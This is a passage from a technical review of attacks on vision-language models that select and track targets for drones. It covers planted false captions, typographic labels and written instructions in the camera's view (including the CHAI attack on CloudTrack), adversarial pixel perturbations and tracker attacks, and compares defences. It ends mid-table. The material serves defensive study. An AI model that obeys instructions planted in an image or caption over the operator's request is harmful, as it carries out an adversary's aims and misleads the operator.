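The paper's own model, BiGrounder, is built on Qwen3-VL-4B. It is trained to write instructions for the element at a given location, and then to find the element from those instructions. This training reduced the gap only to 14.8 points.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar pattern with questions about photographs. When asked for an object's colour in eight different ways, three older models gave the same answer to all eight in 81.7% of cases on average. When a question about size asked which object was smaller instead of larger, agreement fell to about the level of chance, which suggests that the models were responding to keywords and not comparing the objects. A model like that might also treat "with a ladder" and "without a ladder" alike. An adversary who swapped one phrase for the other would then have no effect, but only because the model also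 ignores the difference when operators use the words correctly.

### Comparing answers across paraphrases

A system can use this sensitivity as a warning by giving the model several wordings of the description and selecting an object only if the resulting boxes agree. In the screen test, such a check could have flagged the elements that Qwen3-VL-4B found with some wordings and missed with others. It might not have flagged the elements that the model missed every time, because the wrong answers might also agree.

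Checking each candidate against several wordings takes longer. At CloudTrack's 2.2 seconds per candidate, checking three vans takes 6.6 seconds with one wording and about 26 seconds with four, unless the server runs the checks in parallel.

More seriously, the paraphrases inherit any mistake in the phrase they start from. If "without a ladder" reaches the drone, every faithful rewording also leads to C and the model's answers agree perfectly, so the check can detect an unstable model but not an altered command. The paraphrasing software can also introduce errors. Chang and colleagues found that a rival tool, which swapped individual words, sometimes changed the properties that the description relied on.

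Developers can also train the model for consistency, so that it needs fewer checks in use. He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations*, started with a model that could find a "frisbee" in a photograph but not when the phrase called it a "disc". They trained it to highlight the same region for a phrase and its paraphrase. Its score on ReferIt, a standard test, rose by 7.7 points to 67.4%.

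Their method also shows why agreement isn't enough. Two blank maps match perfectly, so a model rewarded only for matching could learn to highlight nothing. He and colleagues added a second training goal that rewards strong highlights in the region the two maps jointly pick out. This prevents blank maps, but the maps can still agree on the wrong object. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that grade a robot's behaviour against its instructions, likewise treats accuracy and stability under paraphrase as separate properties. A developer choosing a verifier would need to measure both.

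### Misleading text beside an intact phrase

A model often receives other text along with the operator's phrase. This may include mission notes, earlier messages, a caption written by another model or results from a map service. An adversary who can write to any of these doesn't need to change the command itself.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues tested this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (first posted February 2026), using 9,602 descriptions from RefCOCOg. They left the descriptions and photographs unchanged, but before each request they added a sentence saying that the image showed an object on one side, always the side opposite the target. The table shows how much the average overlap between the predicted box and the correct box (IoU) fell, and how often the centre of the predicted box moved towards the false side.

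| Model | Correct boxes without the caption | Relative loss of overlap | Moved towards the false side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-InternVL3-8B | 89.7% | 2% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 6% | 34% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1% | 6% | 31% |
| Vision-R1-7B | 62.4% | 13% | 32% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.7% | 20% | 56% |
| SpaceR | 75.6% | 39% | 57% |
| Video-R1-7B | 49.7% | 52% | 70% |

Every model did worse with the caption, even though the added sentence didn't mention the target and was probably true of many of the photographs, which tend to have some object on either side. In one case, Video-R1 was given a description of a girl in a pink shirt on the left and drew a box over much of the right half of the picture.

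VLAA-Thinker, Vision-R1, SpaceR and Video-R1 are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in reasoning. Three of the four lost more than the original model. SenseNova was trained further from InternVL3-8B and lost far less than that model, so additional training can reduce or worsen this weakness.

The last column counts any movement towards the false side, however small, and a box that moved at random would go that way about half the time. Only Video-R1's 70% is clearly above that. Overlap can also fall because a model drew a less accurate box around the right object. Zhao and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and it doesn't show how often the caption made a model select a different object.

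They also planted the false direction at the start of the model's own reasoning, which requires more access than adding a caption. SpaceR's loss rose to 80% and VLAA-Thinker's to 22%. VLAA-Thinker had resisted the caption well, so a model that resists false text in one place can still be vulnerable to it in another.

The grounding test covered only open models. In a separate test of questions about pictures, closed models from OpenAI and Google also lost accuracy when given false captions, but less than the open models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. Some of the closed models detected the conflict between caption and picture and then attempted to reconcile them, for instance by treating a cooler in the picture as the "bucket" in the caption.

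Letting the open models answer "I'm not sure" didn't solve the problem. With a false caption, they chose that option in fewer than 10% of cases on average, and their accuracy tended to fall slightly. Adding a disclaimer that the caption might be wrong recovered some of the lost accuracy. An adversary won't add such a disclaimer, but a system could attach one to all outside text. However, disclaimers also made the models less accurate when the caption was true.

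Training works better, at least for questions about pictures. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a mix of true and false captions, and its accuracy with false captions came close to its accuracy without any. They included true captions so that the model wouldn't learn to reject every caption. Drone agents have a related difficulty. The models that Ferrag and colleagues tested were much worse at identifying the underlying weakness than at detecting an attack. A drone has to identify whether its text or its camera is at fault before it can choose which to rely on.

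The simplest precaution is to give the grounding model only the operator's phrase and the image. This keeps out false notes, but also notes that could have helped, such as a message that van A arrived before decoy D.

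## Written words in the camera's view

Zhao and colleagues put the false captions in their experiment directly into the model's prompt. An adversary who can't reach the prompt can place words in the camera's view instead, because a vision-language model reads any legible text in the picture. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

If van A carries the name of a firm, Miller, and somebody puts the same name on van B, "the van marked Miller" fits both. The model would fail more seriously if it relied on a label that the rest of the picture contradicts, such as the word "ladder" on a van that has no ladder.

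### Why a model treats a label as evidence

Writing is often the best clue to what something is. A jar of flour and a jar of icing sugar may look the same apart from their labels, and models learn to use such clues from their training data. CLIP, which VIRO uses to compare objects with words, was trained on 400 million pictures paired with text from the web to give each picture and its text similar internal representations. It classifies an object as a van or not by how closely the representation of the picture matches that of a phrase such as "a photo of a van".

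*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) explains that words in a picture can activate the same features as the operator's description. Those features compete with the object's appearance, so the word "van" on a shed can raise the shed's score as a van. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces the effect to particular parts of CLIP's image encoder that carry a disproportionate amount of information about words. Many larger vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder and share the weakness.

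The effect varies widely between models. SCAM, a benchmark of photographs with handwritten false labels, covered 99 models. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, the models' accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average, with individual losses ranging from under 3 points to 66.

Believing a label is reasonable as long as false ones are rare. Bayes' rule gives the effect of seeing the name on a van:

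odds after = odds before × P(name | Miller van) ÷ P(name | other van)

If nine in ten Miller vans carry the name and one in 10,000 other vans does, seeing the name multiplies the odds that a van is Miller's by 9,000. If an adversary puts the name on one in ten of the other vans, seeing it multiplies the odds by only 9. A model trained on ordinary pictures learns something like the first figure, and nothing in the image shows when the second applies.

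### Labels and instructions

Written words can send the drone after van B either as a label, which is a claim about an object, such as that van B belongs to Miller, or as an instruction to the model, such as to follow van B.

A false label can make a model misidentify an object while it is still following the operator's request, whereas a written instruction, if the model follows it, replaces that request with somebody else's. A rule that only the operator may give orders therefore helps against instructions but not labels. Command authentication doesn't help against labels either, because the operator's phrase is genuine and arrives with a valid tag.

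To use a false label, the adversary also needs to know roughly how the operator described the target, because a false "Miller" is useless if the operator asked for the van with a ladder. An instruction doesn't require this knowledge, because it can be the same whatever the operator typed.

Some signs are worded as labels but work as commands. In another of Burbano and colleagues' tests, a sign on a dangerous roof claimed that the roof was safe to land on, and a drone looking for a safe roof would act on that claim as if it were an order. The signs in CHAI's attack on CloudTrack were labels, although CHAI stands for "command hijacking".

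### The attack on CloudTrack

Burbano and colleagues asked CloudTrack's verifier to find a car belonging to the Santa Cruz Police Department. The attacker knew this description and wanted the verifier to accept a particular civilian car. An attacker could plausibly know the description if a police force often searches for the same kinds of vehicle.

The images came from a driving simulator and showed streets from a drone's viewpoint, with varied positions, heights and camera angles. Some cars were dark and looked a little like police cars, while others were light-coloured and didn't. Without an attack, the correct answer was always no. Burbano and colleagues added the words to the finished images, so glare, dirt and curved bodywork didn't affect the lettering.

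They tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with open weights, as verifiers. They developed the attack on one set of images, then tried it on a separate set. The table shows how often the models accepted the attacker's car.

| Verifier | Images | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Known | 0.0% | 77.0% | 92.0% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | Known | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% |
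| GPT-4o | New | 0.0% | – | 91.0% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | New | 15.0% | – | 66.5% |

InternVL2.5 accepted about one ordinary car in seven without any attack, so the attack accounts for 51.5 of the 66.5 percentage points on new images. GPT-4o made no such mistakes, and almost all of its 91.0% is due to the attack. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the attack carried over to new images better with GPT-4o because GPT-4o is better at reading.

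SceneTAP, an earlier method from 2025, uses a vision-language model to choose misleading text and a place for it that looks natural in one picture. It makes a new sign for every picture, so it has no results on new images. An attacker in the street can't tailor a sign to a single frame, because nobody outside the system knows exactly which frame the drone will use. CHAI instead searches for words that work across many views.

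When Burbano and colleagues applied a rain filter to the new images, the attack's success rate was 80.1% with GPT-4o and 76.5% with InternVL2.5. The InternVL2.5 rate was ten points higher than without the filter, probably by chance, since there is no obvious reason rain would help the attack. The paper's summary gives a top rate of 95.5% for CloudTrack, but the highest figure in its results tables is 92.5%.

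These results cover only the verifier's answers. They don't include a flight in which a tracker then followed the wrong car, although CloudTrack would normally start tracking whatever the verifier confirmed. The images also contained no genuine target, like the yard after van A has left, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the real car and a labelled decoy are both in view. If the verifier accepted both, the operator would have the same trouble as with vans A and D.

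The prompt that Burbano and colleagues publish also lacks CloudTrack's instruction to answer yes when in doubt. With that instruction, the verifier might have accepted ordinary cars more often, even without a label.

The same study misled a model that was choosing a landing site. It also used printed signs to mislead a small ground robot that was deciding whether to stop. Neither task involved selecting an object from a description.

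### What the false label supplied

One scene from the CloudTrack test shows why the label was so effective. It contained an unmarked police cruiser and a black civilian sports car. Without an attack, the verifier rejected both. It recognised the cruiser as a police car but found no markings to confirm which department owned it, and it described the sports car as a generic vehicle.

Burbano and colleagues then put the department's name on the sports car. The verifier accepted the car and cited the writing as its reason. It still rejected the cruiser, which had no visible link to Santa Cruz.

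Burbano and colleagues interpret this as text overriding what the model sees, which is partly right, since a sports car is unlikely to be a patrol car. But only markings could show that a car belonged to Santa Cruz, as the description required, and neither car had any before the attack. The false label supplied this missing evidence, and the same words on a real patrol car would have been a good reason to identify it as a match.

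"The white van with a ladder, next to the blue truck" leaves less for a written label to supply, because the colour, ladder and truck are all visible. A label reading "ladder" on a van without one would have to outweigh the sight of its bare roof. The CloudTrack experiment tested only one description, and not this one, so it can't show how well an attack would work here. The light-coloured cars in its images are some evidence that a label can outweigh appearance, but the results don't separate light cars from dark ones.

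### Why the choice of words matters most

Burbano and colleagues also tested the words and their appearance separately. With poorly chosen words in an optimised design, the attack on CloudTrack never succeeded with GPT-4o and succeeded 40.5% of the time with InternVL2.5. With well-chosen words in a plain design, it succeeded 86.5% of the time with GPT-4o and 84.8% with InternVL2.5. Optimising both raised the rates to 92.0% and 92.5%, respectively.

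The comparison is a little unfair, because SceneTAP produced the poor words when it failed to find the best wording. But Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, reached the same conclusion when they tested defenses. They asked two models questions about 600 pictures with misleading text, and the models' average accuracy was 57.1%. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the text raised it only to 64.6%. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the models' 88.9% on the original pictures.

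Lu and colleagues then varied the subject of the replacement text. Text relevant to the question influenced the answer much more than irrelevant text did, and if the text was irrelevant to the question, whether it suited the picture made little difference. An adversary who can guess the operator's description therefore knows most of what they need to make an effective label, and an odd typeface is a poor warning sign of one.

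This gives the operator some protection. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of attacks on wearable cameras, assumes that the attacker knows the kind of scene but not the user's exact request. The best the attacker can do is choose text that works well on average over the likely requests:

average success = P(request 1) × success on request 1 + P(request 2) × success on request 2 + …

An operator might ask for "the van marked Miller" 60% of the time and "the white van with a ladder" 40% of the time. If a false name works 90% of the time against the first description and never against the second, it succeeds 54% of the time overall. That rate can be lower if the operator rarely relies on markings.

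### A label in competition with the real object

Iranmanesh and Liu tested something closer to a choice between objects. In a simulated home, a robot had to find a named object, pick it up and take it to another place. The object was in the scene, but the robot would usually come first to a sticker with the object's name on it.

The robot performs poorly even without an attack, and it completed the whole task in only 10 of 1,199 trials. In another 49, it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu used these 59 trials because they could attribute any wrong choice in them to the sticker. The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 (67.8%).

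In 37 cases, it picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, it took a knife that was partly hiding the sticker, because the word was visible in the background of the knife's cut-out. CloudTrack also includes some background in its cut-outs, so it might treat a sign beside a van as evidence about the van.

Raising the minimum score wouldn't have helped, because the sticker matched the same words as the requested object and scored in the same range. CLIP gave the requested object between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. Requiring a minimum margin between the two best candidates might have helped if the sticker and the object had been in view together, but the robot tended to see the sticker first. It then saved the sticker's position on its map as the requested object's position and sometimes returned there later without checking again. A drone's tracker would similarly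 stay on a mislabelled van after the label had gone out of sight.

The robot was vulnerable partly because Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to it, to represent systems that rely on such a model. The agent they started from identifies objects with a detector called DETIC, which they say written words don't fool. Their result therefore shows what a false label can do to a robot that relies on CLIP, and also that a developer can avoid the problem by choosing a component that written words don't fool.

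### Instructions written in the scene

An instruction doesn't have to match the operator's description, so an adversary can prepare it without knowing what the operator will ask for. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models, assuming an attacker who knew at most the name of the model or system and couldn't send it test queries. The attack succeeded in 70% to 98% of trials in simulated homes and cities. On a ground vehicle with a camera, it succeeded more than 80% of the time as distance, lighting, text angle and motion blur varied.

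Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, found that models usually ignored written instructions in an image when these conflicted with the user's request. They tested seven models as agents that edited pictures or controlled a robot arm. In their comparison of defences, the undefended models followed the misleading text between 0% and 11.5% of the time. More forceful wording raised the average rate at which GPT-4o followed the text in the picture-editing test from 7.8% to 28.7%.

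The two studies measured different things. Ling and colleagues chose the wording and position of their text carefully, and their tasks included answering questions about a scene, where text in the picture may be the only thing that suggests a particular answer. Chang and colleagues gave their agents an explicit command, which the text had to override. A drone following a described van also has an explicit command, so Chang's lower figures may be the better guide, though neither study tested target selection. For an adversary who knows the description, a label looks like the more promising attack because it doesn't have to override the command.

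### Newer and larger models

A better model may be more susceptible to a false label because it can read and follow text more reliably. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that written instructions worked better on models with more parameters, because those models were better at following instructions in general.

In the most recent results, GPT-5 could read the text in Chang and colleagues' pictures but followed none of the misleading text and only 3.7% of the helpful text, such as warnings the user would want it to heed. GPT-4o, an older model, followed 8.0% of the misleading text and 65.0% of the helpful text. GPT-5 seems to have resisted the misleading text because it gave little weight to writing of any kind.

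Lu and colleagues tested false labels. The table shows the share of questions that two models answered correctly when the picture contained misleading text.

| Pictures | InternVL3.5-8B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SCAM, text added digitally | 67.6% | 99.0% |
| SCAM, real handwritten labels | 78.7% | 99.1% |
| SceneTAP | 59.3% | 86.8% |
| Text proposed by a vision-language model | 4.5% | 54.8% |

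GPT-4.1-mini was almost immune to simple labels but still vulnerable to text that another model wrote to mislead it. Replacing that text raised its score in the last row from 54.8% to 76.7%, so the text had caused a large part of the errors. A test that uses only simple labels could make a verifier look much safer than it is. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, and the CloudTrack results come from even older models.

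The small size of writing seen from the air limits these attacks. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), which tested how well text in images got past models' safety rules, letters 6 pixels high had almost no effect on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) tested false labels instead, and found that text of that size still lowered the accuracy of older models by 11%. A van 30 pixels long has little room for anything larger. But a drone too high to read a false name on van B is also too high to read the real one on van A, and it becomes vulnerable again as it descends to check.

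### Hiding or replacing the text

One defence is to remove all writing from the image before the model processes it. If CloudTrack had done this, the verifier would probably have rejected both the sports car and the cruiser, as it did before the attack. But it would also have rejected a genuine patrol car, because only the markings identify the department. A drone with this defence could not find "the van marked Miller" either.

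Chang and colleagues measured this drawback with a filter that removed writing from the picture. The filter blocked all the misleading text from reaching GPT-4o's picture-editing agent, but it also blocked all the helpful text.

Asking the model to be careful is a less drastic defense but a much weaker one. Lu and colleagues tried a method that first tells the model to inspect the picture for suspicious text or logos. It corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors caused by the misleading text, and it turned 2% to 13% of the right answers into wrong ones.

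Their own method, QuISE, replaces text:

1. The model lists the writing in the picture and picks out whatever might influence its answer.
2. Software makes two copies of the picture and replaces that writing with words that have nothing to do with the question or the scene. Each copy gets different words.
3. The model answers the question for both copies. If the answers agree, QuISE uses them. Otherwise, it keeps the answer to the original picture.

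QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors across four models and made about 1% of the correct answers wrong. The agreement rule is meant to protect questions that depend on real writing. If someone asks what is written on a shop sign, the model will give different answers for the two edited copies, so QuISE goes back to the original. With one of the models, QuISE kept 80% of the performance on questions that required reading, compared with 40% for a version that used only one edited copy.

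The rule gives less protection to a verifier. CloudTrack asks a yes-or-no question, and for a genuine Santa Cruz patrol car, both edited copies would be missing the department's name. The model would probably answer no to both, so QuISE would accept the matching answers and reject the right car. The reading tests wouldn't have revealed this because they used open questions, where replacing a word usually changes the answer. An operator who wanted to use QuISE with CloudTrack would need to test it on real markings first.

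Developers with access to a model's weights can also adjust the parts of the image encoder that carry written words. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, this made several larger models more accurate on mislabelled pictures, with no retraining. Developers could do this with InternVL running on their own server, but not with paid access to GPT-4o. If a drone needs to read markings, they would also have to check that it still can after the adjustment.

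### Judging whether the text is relevant

Chang and colleagues argue that a system shouldn't treat all writing alike, because a robot that ignores every sign will also ignore "road closed". Their method calls the model three times. The first call lists any writing or symbols in the picture. The second compares them with the user's request and classifies them as helpful or misleading. The third plans the action, following either the text or the user based on that classification.

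The table shows how often GPT-4o's picture-editing agent followed the text. Misleading text was an instruction to make a different edit or do another task. One example of helpful text was a warning that the picture was under copyright.

| Defence | Misleading, plain wording | Misleading, most effective wording | Helpful, plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 28.7% | 55.9% |
| Filter that removes text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
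| Separate judgement | 1.1% | 0.7% | 99.0% |

The method also worked with most of the other models. It raised GPT-5's use of helpful text from 3.7% to 97.0%, though the small DeepSeek model reached only 38.0%. The judging step is essential, because when the system only listed the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed misleading text more often than they did with no defence. Gemini's rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0% and Claude's from 11.5% to 29.1%. After the first call copies the words into the prompt, they look much like any other text there.

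A test of relevance should work reasonably well for a drone in the yard against a sign that says which van to follow, because the sign conflicts with the operator's request. A false label is harder to catch. The name "Miller" on van B is relevant to an operator looking for the Miller van, just as the department's name on the sports car was relevant. The better a label matches the description, the more relevant it looks, so the test is most likely to pass the labels that do the most harm.

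To check whether a claim is true, the judge needs something to compare it with. Chang and colleagues report one case where the picture contradicted the claim, based on Burbano and colleagues' landing test. A sign labelled a roof as safe when there were people on it. The unprotected model chose that roof, but the full system detected the people and chose the other one. The contradiction is weaker for the sports car, because nothing in the picture rules out that it belongs to the police.

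Three calls also take longer than one. If each call took as long as CloudTrack's current check, going through thirty vans in a car park would take over three minutes.

### Requiring evidence other than text

A verifier could instead accept writing as support for a description, but never as the only support. Burbano and colleagues discuss filters, further training and provable defences but don't test any of them. The other experiments here don't test this rule on target selection either, but Burbano and colleagues' police-car example suggests how it might work.

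The system would split the description into two questions. With the writing hidden, it would ask whether the object is a police car. With the writing visible, it would ask whether the car belongs to Santa Cruz. It would accept a car only if both answers were yes. These are the likely answers, judging by what the verifier said about the two cars:

| Car | Police car? (writing hidden) | Santa Cruz? (writing visible) | Outcome |
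|---|---|---|---|
| Marked patrol car | Yes | Yes | Accepts |
| Unmarked cruiser | Yes | No | Rejects |
| Sports car with a false label | No | Yes | Rejects |
| Unmarked cruiser with a false label | Yes | Yes | Accepts wrongly |

The rule would have stopped the attack in the example. It fails in the last row, but there the adversary needs both a label and a car that looks like a police car, which costs far more than a label alone. The rule helps less in the yard, since almost any white van could belong to Miller.

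The rule also depends on software finding all the writing. If it misses a word on the sports car, the answer to the first question is no longer independent of the label. And some objects are hard to recognise without their lettering. A delivery van with its writing hidden looks like any other van, so the first question has to ask for something that shape and colour can establish.

Many descriptions don't mention writing, and for those the system can hide any words in the picture. "The white van with a ladder, next to the blue truck" doesn't rely on writing, so removing every word would take away the adversary's label and almost nothing the operator needs. Software could read the description before the drone takes off and decide whether to hide the writing. For "the van marked Miller", only the writing distinguishes A from a mislabelled B, and any further evidence has to come from outside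 the picture, such as a known position or an operator who saw which van arrived first.

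## Altered images and poisoned models

Hiding the writing in a picture gives no protection against an adversary who alters the pixels. In the notation used earlier, the adversary adds a perturbation δ, often too small for a person to notice, to the image before the model receives it:

*b* = *f*(*c*(*S*) + δ, *T*)

An adversary can also tamper with the model *f* in advance, by planting a backdoor during training.

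### How a small change moves the match

A grounding model scores the regions of an image from a huge number of pixel values, most of which matter very little individually. But anyone who has the model's weights can calculate which way to nudge each value to raise one region's score and lower another's.

Suppose van A scores 0.90 and van B scores 0.55. The part of the image that affects the scores is 200 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 120,000 values in all, each on a scale from 0 to 255. If changing one value by one level changes the gap by a millionth, changing them all by one level, each in the right direction, narrows it by 0.12. Changing them all by three levels narrows it by 0.36 and puts B ahead. Random noise of the same strength would typically change the gap by only about 0.001, because its effects in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

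Real models don't respond this evenly, but the example shows why a model that handles grainy pictures well can fail on one that looks clean. Requiring a minimum score or margin may not help much, because the adversary can keep adjusting the image until B meets both.

Researchers usually limit the change to each colour value, writing the limit as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. With ε = 8/255, no value changes by more than 8 levels.

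### Three aims of an attack

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, defined three aims for attacks on grounding:

- An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong box.
- An exclusive targeted attack makes every description lead to one box that the attacker has chosen.
- A permuted targeted attack rotates the boxes among the objects. In the yard, the description of A would lead to B, the description of B to C, and the description of C to A.

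They tested MiniGPT-v2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the three RefCOCO collections of ordinary photographs. The attacker had full access to the model (a white-box attack) and could change each colour value by up to 16 levels. The table averages the results over all the test sets.

| Aim | What the figures count | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, disrupting the image features | Correct boxes | 81.2% | 23.2% |
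| Untargeted, disrupting the written coordinates | Correct boxes | 81.2% | 38.9% |
| Exclusive targeted | Boxes the attacker wanted | 0.1% | 61.8% |
| Permuted targeted | Boxes the attacker wanted | 8.9% | 30.1% |

(The paper's text gives 33.9% for the second row, but the results it lists average 38.9%.)

Of the three attacks, the permuted attack most resembles sending a drone after van B, and it was the least successful, with a gain of 21 percentage points. The exclusive attack always aimed for the top left corner of the picture, whatever was there, so it shows that an attacker can control the coordinates, but it doesn't show how easily they could move the box to another object. The untargeted figures include boxes that were badly drawn or contained nothing of interest. MiniGPT-v2 dates from 2023, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest.

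### Errors that begin after a correct selection

A drone can select the correct van and then follow a different one. Its tracker compares each new frame with the data it has stored about the target, so an error that enters that stored data can affect later frames even after the attack has stopped.

Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque (2025) tested this in *See No Evil* on two trackers that use a description throughout the video, TransRMOT and TempRMOT. Their attack, VEIL, disrupts the tracker's memory and its matching of words to objects. The white-box attack, with a cap of 8 levels, altered two consecutive frames for TransRMOT and five for TempRMOT. The videos came from Refer-KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car.

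| Tracker | Condition | HOTA | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRMOT | No attack | 69.7 | 6.1% |
| TransRMOT | Pixels altered | 56.3 | 9.3% |
| TempRMOT | No attack | 68.7 | 0.2% |
| TempRMOT | Pixels altered | 49.9 | 4.3% |

HOTA is a score out of 100 that combines how well a tracker finds objects and how well it keeps their identities apart. An identity switch occurs when the tracker's label for an object changes, either because the label moved to another object or because the tracker gave the same object a new one. These results therefore show that VEIL disrupts tracking, but not that an attacker can transfer the track to an object of their choice.

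TempRMOT keeps the last eight frames in memory, which protects it against brief attacks. In a test on one video, altering a single frame caused immediate identity switches at a rate of 47% in TransRMOT but only 8% in TempRMOT. But after five altered frames, TempRMOT's HOTA fell from 89.3 to 35.3, slightly below TransRMOT's 36.7, because altered frames had replaced most of the clean ones in its memory.

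A longer memory seems to help, though how much is unclear. With two altered frames, Bouzidi and colleagues report a HOTA of 43.1 for a two-frame memory and 58.0 for an eight-frame one. But another of their tests, apparently with the same video and settings, gives 45.5 for eight frames.

### Pushing a tracker towards a distractor

SAM2, a general model for following an object through a video, can start from a box instead of a description, as CloudTrack's onboard tracker can. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, November 2026) presents DistractAttack, a white-box attack on SAM2. The attack searches for parts of the scene that SAM2 already tends to confuse with the target, then alters the image to strengthen the confusion.

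They tested the largest version of SAM2.1 on 100 frames from each of 104 videos. In one setting, the attacker added the same perturbation to every frame, capped at 8 levels. In the other, the attacker altered only the first frame, capped at 4 levels. The shares in the last two columns are out of the frames in which the target was visible.

| Condition | Average overlap with target | Box completely off target | No target reported |
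|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.836 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Every frame altered | 0.420 | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| First frame altered | 0.076 | 9.3% | 65.7% |

Altering only the first frame did more damage overall, because SAM2 relies on that frame to identify the target. But this mostly made the target disappear from the tracker's output, which an operator could notice. A box that is completely off target is closer to spoofing, though the attacker can't choose where it goes, and it may contain bare tarmac instead of another van.

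If CloudTrack loses its target, it could still select the wrong one, because it restarts from the nearest detection, which could be van B. The SAM2 experiments didn't include this kind of restart.

The evidence is mixed on whether the attack works better in scenes full of lookalikes (distractors), such as a lorry park. With every frame altered, the rate of off-target boxes was 18.4% on underwater videos chosen for their distractors and 4.5% on GOT-10k, a general collection. But two other collections had nearly the same rate, 11.0% for one chosen for its distractors and 11.7% for one that was not.

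The attacker may not need access to the exact tracker in use. Perturbations calculated for SAM2 or one of four trackers built on it also worked on the others. When only the first frame was altered, average overlap on the other trackers was between 0.08 and 0.19. However, all five share the same SAM2.1 weights, so this doesn't show that the attack would work on an unrelated tracker.

### Whether the description keeps a tracker on target

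A tracker that has the operator's description could in principle use it to switch back from B to A. *DISTRACT* (Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar, October 2026) tested whether trackers do this. The study involved no adversary or perturbations, and covered 240 target-distractor pairs in 172 videos of people dancing, playing sport and walking in crowds, as well as more general scenes.

Each of the five trackers started on the correct object in a clean frame. The tracker then received a description of the target, a description of the distractor, an unrelated description or a generic instruction. Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar repeated the test with increasing blur, noise, pixelation and compression.

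Three of the trackers, UVLTrack, MMTrack and DUTrack, behaved almost the same regardless of the description. With the correct description and clean video, they were on target in 62% to 68% of frames, so their accuracy had room to rise or fall. In UVLTrack, the difference between the correct and the conflicting description was detectable at 14 of 25 internal stages, but not reliably at the stage just before it draws the box. Typing a more careful description does not protect an operator who uses trackers like these.

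The other two, Molmo2 and JointNLT, did respond to the text. Molmo2's share of frames on target in the dance videos was 25 percentage points lower when it had the distractor's description instead of the target's, and JointNLT's share in the crowd videos was 27 points lower. A correct description helped less when compared with a generic instruction. It raised Molmo2's share by 2 to 8 points, while its effect on JointNLT ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 17. A tracker that uses the description can therefore recover from some errors, but an adversary who alters the description during a flight can also mislead it.

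Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar found 14 cases in which the text clearly affected accuracy on clean video. In four, the effect shrank reliably under at least one type of degradation. In the other ten, they found no reliable change, which doesn't prove the effect stayed the same. So it is hard to predict whether text will help more or less when haze or a weak link degrades the video.

The percentages for the dance, sport and crowd videos are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar chose some of those pairs because Molmo2 had already moved to the distractor when given the distractor's description. A check of all the eligible pairs showed the same pattern, though some effects were smaller.

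### Repairing frames and retraining trackers

One defence is to remove the perturbation before a frame reaches the tracker. *LRR* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) does this by rebuilding each pixel from its neighbours in the current frame and the previous few frames. A perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so rebuilding them can destroy it while leaving the target recognisable.

A category name, such as "van", guides part of the repair. CLIP chooses the name by comparing the first picture of the target with a list of names and picking the best match. A small network then uses the name to adjust where in the image the system samples to rebuild each pixel.

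The tests included UAV123, a set of 123 videos filmed from drones. The table gives the precision of a tracker called SiamRPN++, which is the share of frames in which it placed the target close to its true position. Chen and colleagues tried three versions of adversarial training, which trains the tracker on attacked images, and the table shows the best one for each row.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | LRR without language | LRR |
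|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| RTAA | 41.2% | 55.6% | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| IoU Attack | 70.5% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| CSA | 46.5% | 74.2% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| SPARK | 40.8% | 41.3% | 78.1% | 79.3% |

LRR restored nearly all of the lost precision. Most of that improvement came from rebuilding the pixels, and language added only 0.2 to 2.0 points under attack. Adversarial training worked well against CSA, particularly when it used examples generated by CSA, but barely helped against SPARK.

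The repair takes about 39 milliseconds per frame on a workstation graphics card, or roughly 25 frames per second. A drone's onboard computer would probably be slower. The repair also can't correct a bad first picture of the target, because it uses that picture as its guide.

All four attacks date from 2020 or 2021, before LRR existed, so none was designed to get past it. An attacker who knows about a defence can account for it when calculating a perturbation that will survive it. This is called an adaptive attack, and it is a much harder test.

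Gebremedhin and colleagues tested their two defences with adaptive attacks, recalculating DistractAttack against each. One defence, Robust-SAM, adjusts part of SAM2's image encoder through adversarial training on attacked examples from 5,000 videos. The other gives less weight to memories from frames in which the tracker was unsure of the target.

| Defence | Overlap, every frame altered | Off target, every frame altered | Overlap, first frame altered | Off target, first frame altered |
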